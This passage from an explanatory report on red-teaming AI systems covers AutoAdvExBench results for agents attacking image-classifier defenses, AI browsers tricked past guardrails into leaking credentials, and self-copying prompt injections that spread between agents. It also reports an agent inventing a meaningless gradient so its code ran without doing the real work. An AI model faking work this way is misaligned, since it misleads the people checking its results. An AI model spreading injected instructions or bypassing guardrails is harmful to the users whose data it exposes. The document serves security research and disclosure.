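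Outside testing and in-house work can also overlap. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public competition, has co-authors from Gray Swan AI (a security company), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both government institutes.

Independent researchers usually have access only to the finished product, but that can be enough to find serious problems. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their guardrails. An outsider using gradients against a closed model would need a substitute for the model as well as surrogates for any non-differentiable steps, and errors in either could make the attack fail. Since Hofer and colleagues' gradient-based injections rarely transferred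 to closed models, direct search is usually more practical for text.

### Can AI agents do the testing?

An evaluator attacking an unfamiliar defense has to read its code, find any step that blocks the gradient, and replace it with one that gives a useful gradient. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could do this work. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image-classifier defenses and 24 cleaner versions from a self-study course. An agent received a defense's code and 1,000 images to alter within a fixed limit. It succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

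General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that worked through four stages: running the defense on an image, making the calculation differentiable, trying a single gradient step, and extending this into an attack with many steps. The table shows how many of the 51 research defenses each of three models got through at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
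|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defense | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 22 |
| Attack with one gradient step | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Attack with many steps | 5 | 3 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 20 defenses before it got to gradients, often because it couldn't convert complicated code into the required form. It failed on nine more when it tried to make the defense differentiable, almost always because a non-differentiable step had no simple replacement. Another nine had gradients that were useless for finding adversarial examples. In one of these cases, the agent had given a non-differentiable step an invented gradient that was just the sum of the input pixels. The code ran, but the invented gradient was unrelated to the real step.

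Success on the teaching examples was a poor guide to success on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching examples but 13% of the research defenses. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer of the teaching examples (54%) but more of the research defenses (21%). Some of the failures were due to old software. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have broken 31% of the research defenses.

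Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported better results in the paper's July version. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the teaching examples and 30% of the research defenses, and the strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%.

These figures are probably out of date. Searches in December 2026 found no results on this benchmark from models released that year, and the project's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, list nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AI agents have since become much better at programming. The closest newer evidence is *Claudini*, which presents its AI-written attack algorithms as a step toward fully automated testing, in which an agent studies each new defense and adapts its attack. But *Claudini* started from working attack code, so it didn't test whether an agent can get a useful gradient out of someone else's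 research code, the stage where many of the earlier agents failed.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In the March 2025 tests, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. A developer could afford to run such an agent on every new version of a product, but when an attack failed, a person would still need to check whether the agent had simply got stuck.

### Disclosing what the tests find

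Researchers who find a weakness in a commercial system often tell the developer before they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, received advance notice of the findings in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success* (2024). Companies also report flaws in each other's products, as the browser maker Brave did with Comet (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI disclosed the vending machine agent's weaknesses, and new safeguards were still in testing when it published its account.

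Pipelines make it harder for red-teamers to know whom to report a vulnerability to. One company may supply the model, another the agent software and a third the image processing, and an attack may depend on all of them. The company that can fix the problem most easily may not be the one whose component caused it. For example, a developer can retrain a model or change a filter in weeks, but replacing the camera chips in phones that people already own is rarely practical.

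Researchers disagree about how much to publish. *Claudini* favors openness, arguing that the vulnerabilities exist anyway, so secrecy mainly helps attackers who would find them on their own. This argument is strongest when defenders can act on the information, and weaker for a ready-made attack tool, which can save an attacker work even if the weakness is well known.

OpenAI publishes some of its findings but keeps GPT-Red internal because it trained the model to cause harm. In September 2026, the company described injections that make an agent copy the injected text into its own emails or files, where other agents may read it. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that OpenAI discovered these injections in June while training GPT-5.6 and had seen no sign of them outside its training environments. OpenAI published examples and began training future models to resist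 such injections.

Researchers could similarly withhold a learned surrogate's trained network but publish how closely it matched the real step and how often the attacks worked. Withholding the network would make the results harder for other researchers to check. Carlini and colleagues released their whole benchmark, which poses less risk because its targets are research defenses rather than products in use.
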